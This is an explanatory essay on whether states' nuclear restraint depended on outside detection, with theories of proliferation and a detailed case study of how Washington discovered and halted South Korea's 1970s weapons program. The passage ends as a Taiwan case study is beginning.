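# Did nuclear restraint depend on intelligence detection?

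## What is nuclear restraint, and how could it depend on detection?

A state practices nuclear restraint when it could build nuclear weapons but does not acquire them. Some of these states never started weapons work, while others started and then ended or suspended it, which scholars call a reversal. Restraint is much more common than acquisition. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) cited an estimate that about thirty countries already had the industry and expertise to build them in a crash program.

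According to Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the US government and others in the 1960s expected fifteen to twenty-five nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s, and some forecasts from the 1970s ran as high as thirty-five by the end of the 1980s. Nuclear technology spread much as forecasters had feared, but few governments used it to build weapons. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists twenty-eight countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued a bomb, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys.

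Scholars disagree about why states have held back from building nuclear weapons. Demand-side explanations hold that leaders or societies saw little use in the bomb, or more benefit in doing without it. Critics answer that the best-known reversals, South Korea's and Taiwan's, came after the United States discovered secret work and threatened to withdraw support. If the critics are right, a good part of the world's restraint depended on detection, meaning that an outside government or inspectorate learned of weapons-related work, by whatever means. Anyone who cites nuclear restraint as proof that states can hold back from a dangerous technology, including AI, needs to know how much of that restraint depended on detection.

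### Two routes to the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that analysts generally regard getting this material as the hardest step in a weapons project.

Making a bomb from uranium requires enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, nowadays usually with fast-spinning gas centrifuges. The same kind of centrifuge can produce uranium enriched to a few percent, which is enough for an ordinary power reactor, or to the roughly ninety percent that bomb designers prefer.

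The plutonium route starts in a reactor, which makes plutonium as a by-product of burning uranium fuel. The plutonium stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are best for making bomb plutonium, though the common light-water type also produces plutonium usable in a bomb. A plutonium bomb is more intricate than a uranium one. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first, but tested the plutonium design before using it on Nagasaki. Hymans finds neither route clearly easier overall, and most states that sought a bomb worked on both.

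A power reactor has an obvious civilian use. Enrichment and reprocessing plants also have civilian uses, at least on paper. Enrichment makes reactor fuel, and reprocessing reduces waste and recycles plutonium. But Miller points out that a country with a small nuclear energy program can hardly justify either plant economically, so when such a country tries to buy one, outsiders have reason to ask what it is for. In the 1970s exporters proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case the buyer cited its energy program, and the United States partly or entirely succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening its conditions.

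Civilian programs also give an intelligence agency specific targets to watch. They buy regularly from foreign firms, which the agency can monitor or infiltrate, and they have large buildings, known scientists and, usually, inspectors. Watching particular suppliers, sites, materials and people is called targeted detection. It works less well on the uranium route. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest technical skill could build centrifuges at home, with no reactor and almost no signs outsiders could detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

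### What the treaty and the inspectors require

The basic rules come from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help making them. They also agree to safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

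The treaty's fourth article guarantees members the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing. Any member may also leave on three months' notice by invoking its supreme national interest. A government can therefore legally come close to having a bomb and stay there. Keeping the ability to build one quickly, without deciding to, is called hedging.

Under safeguards a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The standard agreement, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material before the state could turn it into a weapon. It also aims for "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection." For decades, however, inspectors went only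 to facilities that the state had declared, and Iraq before 1991 hid much of its program from them. In March 1995 the IAEA's governing board affirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct, which means looking for anything the state left out as well as checking what it listed (IAEA 2013).

It is uncertain how much deterrence this provides. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, found little evidence that the agency had ever prevented a diversion in time, though diversions prevented by fear of inspectors would also leave little evidence. An IAEA booklet describes safeguards as a warning system and a deterrent, but says this is relevant "in very few cases, if any" and puts more weight on reassurance. Distrust among neighbors could itself be a motive for building a bomb, and an outside auditor can dispel that distrust. On that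 view, inspections mainly influence governments that would rather not build a bomb, by showing them that their rivals are not building one either.

### Explanations that start from what states wanted

Sagan set out three models of why states build the bomb, and each also explains why they abstain. In the security model, governments build the bomb to counter a grave military threat, above all a rival's bomb. They abstain when the threat recedes, or when a patron (a stronger state they depend on for security) offers credible protection. In the domestic politics model, a bomb program serves people such as laboratory scientists, military officers and politicians in need of popularity, and governments reverse course when those people lose power. In the norms model, leaders follow their idea of what a modern and respectable state does. Sagan argued that the NPT had changed that idea. France gained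 prestige by testing a bomb in 1960, but by the 1990s Ukraine would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea if it had kept its Soviet weapons. Sagan thought that each model explained some cases well and others badly. A later comparison of cases, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, defends the security model, arguing that security concerns shape both domestic politics and norms.

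Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, linked restraint to who governs and what they need from the world economy. Some governments depend on support from exporters, banks, central bankers and skilled professionals. These groups want foreign markets, loans and technology, all of which an ambiguous nuclear program puts at risk, and they want to shrink the state bureaucracies that such a program supports. Governments that depend on protected industries, state employees, nationalists or religious radicals have less to lose. Solingen applied the argument only to undecided middle-ranking states, not to the original five nuclear powers, and used it to dispute the idea that a patron's protection explains restraint. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course without such a guarantee, while North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel kept their programs despite a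 superpower's commitments.

Hymans asks why any state builds the bomb at all, and argues that most leaders have never much wanted to take so drastic and uncertain a step. The exceptions are "oppositional nationalists," who see their nation as naturally at odds with an outside enemy and at least its equal. Fear and pride together make the bomb feel necessary to them. In a commentary for Smith College, Hymans gave the example of Atal Behari Vajpayee, who ordered India's 1998 tests within weeks of taking office and told his men that "there was no need for much thought." Hymans also makes the strongest argument against crediting the NPT and its inspectors, which is that they became a serious factor only in the mid-1970s, when the gap between capable states and armed ones was already wide. The argument is weaker against the idea that American intelligence and pressure held states back, since both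 were at work well before the treaty.

Rublee (2009) argues in *Nonproliferation Norms* that the movement against nuclear weapons created a social environment that changed how officials valued the bomb. Rublee studied Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany and distinguished three ways this can happen. Officials may be persuaded that they are better off without the bomb. They may still want it but give it up to win approval or avoid censure, which Rublee calls social conformity. Or they may follow the example of a country that matters to them. Only officials who have been persuaded would abstain even if they could build the bomb undetected.

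The other accounts have the same difficulty. In Solingen's account, exporters care about their country's nuclear policy largely because, since the 1970s, foreign governments have made a suspect policy expensive. Sagan argues that norms mattered in Ukraine, but he also calls economic pressure "clearly critical" there and says the treaty made the threats more credible. A government's nuclear aims therefore depend partly on what other governments will do to it, which depends partly on what they know.

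### The case for coercion

Coercion is pressure by threat of harm, such as withdrawing troops or cutting off reactor fuel, loans or arms. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of the bomb, against friends as much as enemies. Its tools ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive attack. Gavin adds in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019) that newer research on these efforts has done much to undermine the older view of the NPT as a grand bargain in which most states freely gave up weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *The Washington Quarterly*, judge the American strategies successful as a group but think their foundations are now eroding.

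Miller has put the claim in its most testable form. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of Miller. Miller's explanation is an American policy, launched in 1976, that made military and economic support conditional on forgoing the bomb. Sanctions have mostly failed against programs already running, which Miller traces to a selection effect in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Governments that fear sanctions never start a program and so are never sanctioned, while those that do start are mostly willing to endure them. A credible threat can still stop a running program, according to Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished.

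A patron cannot threaten a client over a secret laboratory it doesn't know about, and a law that punishes weapons work deters only a government that expects someone to notice. So to the extent that coercion produced restraint, that restraint depended on detection. But detection followed by restraint does not prove that coercion worked, because a government may get caught, face pressure, and give up its weapons work for reasons of its own.

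### A test for each case

For discovery to have produced a reversal, five things must have happened in order:

1. The state did weapons-related work in secret.
2. An outside government or inspectorate detected it.
3. Policymakers believed the finding and thought it serious.
4. They had leverage over the state.
5. The state reversed course because of that leverage.

The chain can break at any point. American intelligence first saw North Korea's reactor under construction in 1982, realized in 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium, and became convinced that the country wanted a bomb only in 1989, seven years after the first sighting. Leverage also varies. When Miller wrote in 2017, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power plants and only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so cutting off supplies could badly hurt most of them. A country with no power reactors,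 no foreign troops on its soil and little trade has much less to lose.

Even an unbroken chain proves only that discovery came before the reversal. Each case also requires asking what would probably have happened had detection failed. Sagan says that no such counterfactual can be answered with certainty, but some evidence helps: how far the work had got, whether the government was already losing interest, and how competent the engineers were. Hymans counts seventeen projects in which a state set out to get the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and Iran's remained open. Those three took about seventeen years on average, compared with seven for the earlier group. Hymans attributes much of the decline to bad management. An undetected program might therefore have failed anyway. It might also have been discovered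 two years later, with the same result. A delay in detection could change the outcome only if it let the state finish its weapons and present them as a fait accompli.

Detection and restraint can stand in several relations, and the five-link chain describes only one of them.

- Discovery set off the reversal. Outsiders found the secret work and applied pressure, and the state stopped. South Korea and Taiwan are the standard examples.
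- Later monitoring kept a promise. The state gave up the bomb for whatever reason, and inspectors or intelligence agencies then made it risky to go back on its word. Here detection explains why the restraint lasted, and something else explains why it began.
- Fear of discovery prevented a start. There was never a program to find, so the only direct evidence would be a record of officials weighing the risk. Most of Miller's argument about sanctions rests on this relation, which is also the hardest to document.
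- The ambition was open. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its soil, and nobody needed a spy to learn of them. Pressure may have mattered a great deal in such a case. Discovery could not have.
- The reversal came without discovery of the decisive work. Outsiders may have had suspicions, but they had not found the thing that mattered when the government decided to stop.

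A country can fit more than one of these at different times. For example, a state may stop because its patron caught it, then keep its promise because the patron is still watching.

### What the surviving evidence favors

The United States has declassified many intelligence reports and diplomatic cables, and retired officials have written memoirs. Miller's chronology of the North Korean program, for instance, relies heavily on CIA papers from the 1980s, and North Korea has published nothing comparable. Historians can often follow an American discovery almost week by week but know very little about the meeting where the other government made its decision. This biases their accounts toward treating American action as the cause of that decision.

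Even where the other side left testimony, it may not help much. South Africa burned its program's plans, design documents and history of decisions before it told the public that the program had existed. Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test without asking questions at the critical meetings or giving reasons, and even scientists who pressed for the test concede that nobody can know her motives. Leaders who explain their decisions have an interest in saying that they served the nation. Sagan adds that scholars too often begin from a decision and work backward to the threat that "must" have caused it. The same habit can lead them to assume that a phone call from Washington caused a reversal.

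There is also a bias in the opposite direction. If a government quietly closed a program that nobody had discovered, the country would look, in the archives now open, as if it had never wanted the bomb. Some cases of apparent free choice may be of this kind, but no one can say how many. Even the known programs are disputed. Miller's list of countries that pursued the bomb after 1954 and Hymans's list, which begins in 1942, each have seventeen names, but not the same ones. Miller's list includes Argentina and Taiwan, which Hymans leaves out, and lacks Yugoslavia, which Hymans includes. President Tito ordered a weapons project in Yugoslavia in 1974, while Hymans concluded from a detailed study that Argentina never had one.

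## How was South Korea's weapons program found and stopped?

General Park Chung-hee, who ruled South Korea from the early 1960s until his assassination in 1979, began seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. The US government knew about the effort by early 1975. In January 1976 Park gave up a French plant that would have supplied plutonium, and that December he suspended the weapons project.

The American side is well documented. Burr (2017) published many of the cables in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, but warns that South Korean records of Park's own decisions may not exist, since it is unclear what happened to Park's papers after his death. Much of the evidence about the program's inner workings comes from a June 1978 CIA report, which Hayes and Moon (2011) quote at length in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

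### Why Park wanted a bomb

Park's reasons fit Sagan's security model closely. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul, and two days later North Korea seized an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. The United States negotiated for a year to get the ship's crew back and took no military action over the plane. Also in 1969, President Nixon announced what became the Nixon Doctrine, under which Asian allies were to take more responsibility for their own defense. Early in 1970 his administration decided to withdraw an army division, 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The historian Se Young Jang, whom Burr cites, calls that withdrawal "a major catalyst" of Park's decision.

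Hayes and Moon put more weight on Nixon's opening to China in 1971. Nixon did not consult Seoul, and Park was left wondering what else the great powers might settle without him. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger told the South Korean foreign minister that the country basically needed to build up its own military and rely on itself. Park's program was already running when Saigon fell to North Vietnam in April 1975, so that defeat cannot explain why he began it, though it can help explain why he resisted American demands later that year.

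Park was afraid of losing his patron, the United States, so it could influence him by threatening to leave or promising to stay. It did both, which is the main reason scholars still disagree about what changed his mind.

### Project 890 and the shopping list

The Agency for Defense Development, the military's research arm, ran the weapons work under the code name Project 890. According to the 1978 CIA report, one physicist had worked on a bomb design there since 1972, with help from an explosives technician, before Park authorized a proper design effort in December 1974. Burr dates the whole project to the early 1970s.

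By 1975 the program had three teams, which worked separately on missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The nuclear team had about fifty scientists and technicians, divided among warhead design, high explosives and computer codes. CIA analysts wrote that it "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence and apparently made little progress." The missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976 and was rebuilding the Nike Hercules, an American antiaircraft missile, to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometers away. Park had approved all this based on a vague briefing, and as of 1978 nobody in his government had written a study of whether the country would be better off with a bomb.

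The weapons program could not succeed without plutonium, which South Korea could not yet make. It needed a suitable reactor and a reprocessing plant, and it tried to buy both. It wanted a Canadian NRX research reactor, the type India had used to make the plutonium for its nuclear test of May 1974. It also wanted Canada's CANDU power reactors, which run on natural uranium and can be refueled while running, which would make it harder for inspectors to notice missing fuel.

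South Korea planned to buy the reprocessing plant from France. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reconstructs the purchase from South Korean archives. Seoul first approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972, ran into American opposition, and turned to the French atomic energy commission that May.

Sources differ on when the deal was made. Burr places the agreement before India's test in May 1974. Choi and Lee date a memorandum of understanding to October 1974 and the contract, with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, to April 12, 1975. Their dates seem more likely to be right because, according to a cable that the National Security Council (1975) cleared on March 3, French officials said they had not yet signed. If those dates are right, Washington had known about the plant for more than four months when Seoul signed the contract.

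### How Washington found out

Declassified cables date the American discovery of South Korea's weapons program to between July 1974 and early 1975, though some later accounts place it in the late 1970s. The cables also let us sort much of what the Americans learned by source.

Some of the evidence came from Park himself. In November 1974 Kissinger's staff prepared an "alert report," meant to flag a problem six to nine months before it became pressing. According to the report, Park had let Korean journalists know that his scientists were under orders to produce an atomic bomb by 1977. At an industrial conference he had said he wanted long-range missiles to retaliate against North Korea. Such openness was odd for the head of a secret program, and it suggests that Park did not entirely mind worrying the Americans.

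The earliest warning came from ordinary diplomatic work. In July 1974 the outgoing U.S. ambassador, Philip Habib, cabled that the embassy had a "visceral feeling" that most senior defense planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. His sources included a newspaper editorial and conversations with South Korean diplomats. One foreign ministry official had disclosed that the defense ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT, which South Korea had signed but not yet ratified. American diplomats at the IAEA in Vienna shared the concern and added that South Korean experts were exploring reprocessing technology in Western Europe, with the aim of building a plant at home.

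American officials also learned what South Korea was trying to buy from the supplier countries. Canada's ambassador told Habib's successor, Richard Sneider, that the Koreans were "anxious" to buy a research reactor and that Canada was reluctant to sell one. In late November 1974, during exploratory American talks with other exporters about common rules for nuclear sales, a French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, told the head of the US arms control agency that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The US embassy in Paris described this as its first confirmation of either deal.

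The contribution of spies is the hardest to measure. The November alert report credited US intelligence with information about the French negotiations, so someone had detected them before de Nazelle spoke. The CIA officer usually named is Richard Lawless, who served at the Seoul station. Oleson (2023), in *Professional Reading*, reviewed Lawless's memoir, which describes how he got a tip about Park's ambitions and how the station used its human sources to support the diplomats. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* credits Lawless with discovering the program and quotes his remark from early 1975 that "something is clearly afoot."

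By early 1975, however, the embassy had been suspicious for half a year. It had also told Washington by telegram that there was a "strong presumption" that the government had decided to begin a weapons program. Lawless's sources may have supplied some of the evidence in that telegram, but censors had removed most of the details from the copy that Burr published. The memoir also has 97 redactions, and Oleson advises reading its accounts of quarrels inside the CIA with some skepticism. Lawless clearly mattered, but the open record doesn't show whether Washington would have reached the same conclusion without him. Cables from diplomats and suppliers suggest that it would have come close.

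An interagency study followed on January 24, 1975. It was still secret when Burr posted his documents in 2017, but the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975) was released in October 2024 with parts blacked out. The legible text mostly lists South Korea's resources, including two American research reactors, neither suitable for making bomb plutonium, and an atomic research institute with 217 professional staff, 45 of them with doctorates. The analysts did not believe South Korea could produce a bomb in less than ten years, and they thought technical problems would hold it back more than a lack of money. The November alert report had given an earlier date, with a bomb possible by 1980 if Seoul broke its safeguards agreements. In the March 3 cable, Washington told the embassy it fully agreed that weapons work had begun.

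Nearly all of this was targeted detection. The Americans followed a few sellers, one research institute and the remarks of a few officials. South Korea was also unusually easy for them to watch because it hosted American troops, had American reactors, and many of its nuclear scientists had trained in the United States. Outsiders had much less information about other programs.

Hayes and Moon conclude that South Korea could not have run a secret program without the United States quickly realizing it, but detection was slower than that suggests. By the time the alert report reached Kissinger, Seoul had been talking to the French for about two and a half years, and the physicist had been at work since 1972. Little had come of either by then. If the CIA's date for Park's authorization is right, Washington learned of his ambition a month before he approved the full design effort.

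### The pressure

The March 1975 cable set out a plan for the United States to keep sensitive technology away from South Korea, press it to ratify the NPT, and watch its nuclear facilities more closely, possibly through regular visits by technically trained staff. According to the cable, refusing to sell certain equipment would also let Park know indirectly that the Americans had noticed. Sneider wanted a blunter approach, advising against "pussy-footing" and recommending that the United States be "direct, early, and firm."

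The first step, getting South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proved easy. It did so in the spring of 1975, and Canadian diplomats told the Americans that Park had agreed largely because Canada had made the CANDU sale depend on it. A less public step that summer was at least as useful. The United States asserted that its nuclear cooperation agreement with Seoul gave it a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in American-supplied reactors, and Seoul accepted this reading. The French plant, if it were ever built, would therefore have much less fuel to reprocess.

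Kissinger hesitated to demand that Seoul cancel the plant, and his officials wondered whether he feared putting too much pressure on an already nervous ally. In a July memorandum, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, National Security Council staff members Lodal and Elliott laid out ways to get the plant cancelled. South Korea wanted a loan from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, to buy its second American power reactor, Kori-2. The French had said they would not object to a cancellation if someone repaid the roughly $4 million their company had spent. Lodal and Elliott thought Seoul would probably give way but were pessimistic about the longer term, "since the basic incentives for ROK nuclear weapons development will remain."

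Kissinger approved the approach, but for months it failed. In late summer Sneider asked the science minister, Choe Hyung-sup, to cancel the contract. Choe professed surprise and called the plant a "learning tool." On September 8 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused outright, arguing that the plant was for study and research and that Japan was doing the same thing without even having ratified the NPT. Sneider answered that Seoul was now putting the Kori-2 loan at risk. Lho refused again later that autumn.

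The rules supported Lho. That same September, the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement covering the French plant. A South Korean official pointed out in Washington that the plant would be open to inspectors, including Americans. Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the worry was having a plutonium facility physically present in South Korea, not whether safeguards worked. The purchase was lawful and by then hardly secret, but intelligence had given the Americans reason to think its purpose was military.

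The most damaging argument against the plant seems to have been a calculation of how much plutonium it could produce. In October, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll met the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, who maintained that the plant was too small to produce material for weapons. Ingersoll's side calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation would yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that cancellation "might be necessary" if Washington insisted.

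Washington did insist. Habib, by then one of Kissinger's advisers, and his colleague Winston Lord saw an "element of bluff" in the Korean position. They wanted to keep up the pressure while holding a moratorium in reserve so that Park could back down without losing face. Kissinger agreed on December 2. One internal memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, proposed warning Seoul that going ahead would cost it $249 million in credits for Kori-2. The threat was credible because congressional committees had already indicated that they were unlikely to approve the credits while the plant was on order. Such loans mattered greatly to South Korea, whose planned power program would cost more than $2 billion, about half of it nuclear, according to the January study.

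At about the same time, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who wanted American missile technology and an advanced computer, became willing to drop the sale. But Gaullist officials who believed in nuclear exports resisted, so he asked President Ford to get Seoul to cancel instead and withheld approval in the meantime. In mid-December, a senior South Korean nuclear official asked the French company about the delay and learned that Giscard doubted Seoul's intentions were purely peaceful. Canada also delayed the agreement it needed to sign before it could deliver the CANDU. In January 1976, South Korea canceled the French contract. Kissinger and Canada's foreign minister agreed that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow," according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

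Project 890 itself continued for most of another year. Hayes and Moon describe meetings at which senior American officials told their South Korean counterparts directly that the program endangered the alliance. Park suspended the program in December 1976.

### Was it the pressure?

In their records, American officials naturally credited American pressure with stopping the program, and some South Korean evidence supports this. Yoon (2008) reported in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* that documents from the period, released by South Korea's foreign ministry in 2008, showed that Park dropped the plan in early 1976 because of strong American opposition. The documents are useful confirmation, but the ministry opposed the program and had good reason to write about the harm to the alliance.

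In the 1978 report, CIA analysts agreed that pressure had been strong, but added that Park's decision to suspend Project 890 was "strongly conditioned by the poor performance of the ADD," the defense agency, and by the lack of any immediate need for a bomb. The CIA gave weight to these causes, which had nothing to do with Washington, even though it might have been expected to credit Washington.

Hayes and Moon go further, arguing that Park backed off in 1976 primarily because the United States had shown that it would stay. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger came to Seoul and agreed with Park that their combined forces could handle a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in a dispute over a poplar tree in the border zone. The United States responded by sending warships and flying daily practice runs with B-52 bombers,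 a larger show of force than Park had expected. The Blue House (1976) seemed reassured even before the killings, judging in its security report for 1975 that the American guarantee had wavered "for a short while" after Vietnam and had since been reaffirmed.

These explanations conflict less when the two decisions are considered separately. Reassurance does not explain the January cancellation well. Schlesinger met Park on August 27, 1975, but Lho still rejected the American demand twelve days later, and the poplar tree crisis came months after Seoul gave up the plant. The bomb designers' incompetence does not explain the cancellation either, because French engineers were going to build the plant. Between Lho's refusals and January, the threats became more specific and France stopped moving forward with the plant.

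Choi and Lee stress France's role. In their account, Seoul quit when it realized that Paris would not deliver, despite the French atomic energy commission's promises. This is denial of supply more than coercion, since a government can be denied something without being persuaded or frightened. But France refused partly because of American diplomacy, which had started from what the Americans knew about Park, so the denial of supply depended on detection as much as the coercion did.

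The December suspension seems to have had more mixed causes. By then there was no French plant, and so no prospect of plutonium soon. The design team was performing badly, and after the summer Park had good reason to expect strong American opposition. He gave up little by suspending the project, and doing so removed a danger to the alliance. Pressure contributed, but the CIA's other two reasons were also important, as was the reassurance that Hayes and Moon describe.

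Some scholars suspect that Park was bargaining all along. On this view, which Choi and Lee partly share, he was willing to give up the program in return for concessions and held out in late 1975 to get more. This would explain his indiscretions, including a June 1975 interview with *The Washington Post* in which he said that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American umbrella. It would also mean that he partly wanted the program to be discovered. But he gained little. Talks about further American nuclear assistance in February and June 1976 lapsed without the revised cooperation agreement Seoul had hoped for. The government would also hardly have needed fifty people working secretly on warheads if it had only been bargaining.

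There are some signs of the domestic politics that Solingen's theory would predict. The CIA reported that a group of officials turned against the program in late 1975, including Park's adviser on heavy industry, O Won-chol, and people from the economic planning board, the electric company and the foreign ministry. Their decisive argument was that the work threatened the American alliance. Such officials needed foreign loans and reactors, but they had gone along with the program until the United States attached serious consequences to it. Hayes and Moon warn that the CIA may have misread the group, since in other accounts O helped Park protect the weapons work.

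The French sale of a plutonium plant would probably have met opposition even if no one had known about Project 890, because India's test had already made exporters nervous and a US senator, Abraham Ribicoff, had publicly attacked the sale by mid-1975. If the sale had gone through, South Korea would still have been far from a bomb. The January 1975 estimate of ten years implied a date of 1985, and even the pessimistic date of 1980 fell after Park's death. A later discovery might therefore also have come in time, although Park's successors would have inherited the plant and perhaps found it harder to give up.

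### What continued after 1976

Park had suspended the project without giving up the idea. Within a week of taking office in January 1977, President Carter ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea, along with the ground troops he intended to withdraw. That May, officials and newspapers in Seoul began to discuss a nuclear option openly. South Korea resumed missile work in September 1977 and test-fired missiles in April 1978.

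In June 1978 the CIA reported no evidence of weapons design, reprocessing or stockpiling of fissile material. The former bomb designers had moved to a directorate working on conventional high explosives, which would be useful experience if a nuclear program restarted. The analysts also noticed purchases of laser equipment that might be the start of a small effort to enrich uranium by laser, a method for which South Korea had no obvious commercial use. Coercion had turned a weapons program into hedging. The CIA thought South Korean leaders tolerated this sort of research because it kept their options open without committing them to anything.

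Carter reversed the troop withdrawal in 1979, and Chun Doo-hwan seized power the following year. Chun had not been caught at anything, but he badly needed the Reagan administration's recognition after a bloody rise to the presidency. In 1981 he scrapped the remaining nuclear and missile work, which he had inherited and Washington disliked, to win U.S. political support.

South Korean scientists later carried out small enrichment and plutonium separation experiments, which came to light only in 2004. According to Wikipedia's *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*, the IAEA called the failure to report them a matter of "serious concern" but accepted that they had produced only very small amounts of material. Its board made no formal finding of noncompliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the agency, thought politics had played the dominant role in that decision.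 The episode shows that laboratory-scale work could escape notice in a country that the United States and the IAEA had good reason to watch, but the amounts were far too small for a bomb, so it does not show that the weapons program survived.

### The debate in Seoul today

South Koreans now debate nuclear weapons in public. In early 2023, The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* cited a survey in which nearly 77 percent thought the country needed its own nuclear weapons program. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Republic of Korea* quotes President Yoon Suk Yeol as saying that year that if the North Korean threat grew worse, South Korea might bring in American tactical nuclear weapons or "build them on our own." The technical obstacles are smaller than they were under Park. Burr mentions South Korean estimates from 2016 that the country could make a testable device in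 six to nine months, though others thought eighteen months more likely.

The United States has kept watching. Under President Biden, the Energy Department put South Korea on its list of sensitive countries, and the Trump administration kept it there. A person familiar with the decision told The Washington Times (2025) that the reasons were South Korean officials' statements about nuclear weapons and a 2023 poll in which 71 percent favored a nuclear deterrent. Both could be found without spying. Hayes and Moon (2011) noted that some South Korean advocates of the bomb would welcome exposure, because an open threat puts the most pressure on Washington to return its own nuclear weapons to South Korea.

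For now the argument is mostly about nuclear latency, the capability that hedging preserves, and nuclear-powered submarines. Kim (2025), in *South Korea's Flirtation with Nuclear Latency*, had found in 2024 that South Koreans were warming to latency while the United States still disapproved, but by November 2025 the conversation seemed to be moving in a different direction. Writing in April, the South Korean researcher Lee (2026), in *Encourage Security Debates*, objects to treating this discussion as a step toward the bomb. Lee points out that Seoul is consulting Washington about the submarines and has stayed without nuclear weapons for decades beside a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbor. Lee blames the 1970s program on anxiety over American troop withdrawals and thinks the same anxiety is influencing the discussion today.

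## Why did Taiwan have to be stopped more than once?

Taiwan promised the United States in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978 that it would avoid work that could lead to a bomb. In 1988 American officials confronted Taiwan over a secret plant for separating plutonium, and this time they made it shut down the reactor that would have supplied the plant.

The government that made these promises, which called itself the Republic of China, had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists. It ruled the island as a dictatorship, first under Chiang Kai-shek and later under his son Chiang Ching-kuo. The United States was its patron under a 1954 defense treaty, but from 1972 was also seeking closer ties with Beijing. Most of the evidence is American, as it is for South Korea. The fullest account of the Taiwanese side is a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, whose main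 findings appear in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*.

### The response to China's bomb

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. According to Hersman and Peters's *Nuclear U-Turns*, Taiwan's leaders called for an American attack on the Chinese program while it was still small, but President Johnson judged force too risky. Two years after the test, Chiang Kai-shek started a secret seven-year project to lay the technical groundwork for nuclear weapons and gave it to the Chungshan Institute, a research body under the defense ministry. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was officially civilian, but FAS's *Taiwan* reports that it shared a site and security perimeter with the Chungshan Institute and that many of its staff were army officers.

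The American embassy heard about the project almost at once. The earliest cables in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr 1999) date from the spring of 1966. That April an official of the state power company asked a visiting IAEA team to look at a site for an extra reactor. He would not explain why, and an American on the team told the embassy. In June Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with friends in the security bureaucracy, reported that Chiang himself was behind the weapons effort and that a deputy defense minister had called it "impractical."

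The defense ministry's 1967 plan would have cost $140 million. It apparently included a heavy-water reactor from the German company Siemens, and the U.S. embassy in Taipei wanted Washington to block the sale. The State Department refused, reasoning that the United States could not object in good faith if the reactor came with IAEA safeguards. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised Chiang on science, stopped the purchase by persuading Chiang that the military's plan cost too much and was bound to lead to a confrontation with the United States. Some officers later called Wu a traitor for this, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

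### A Canadian reactor and the search for a reprocessing plant

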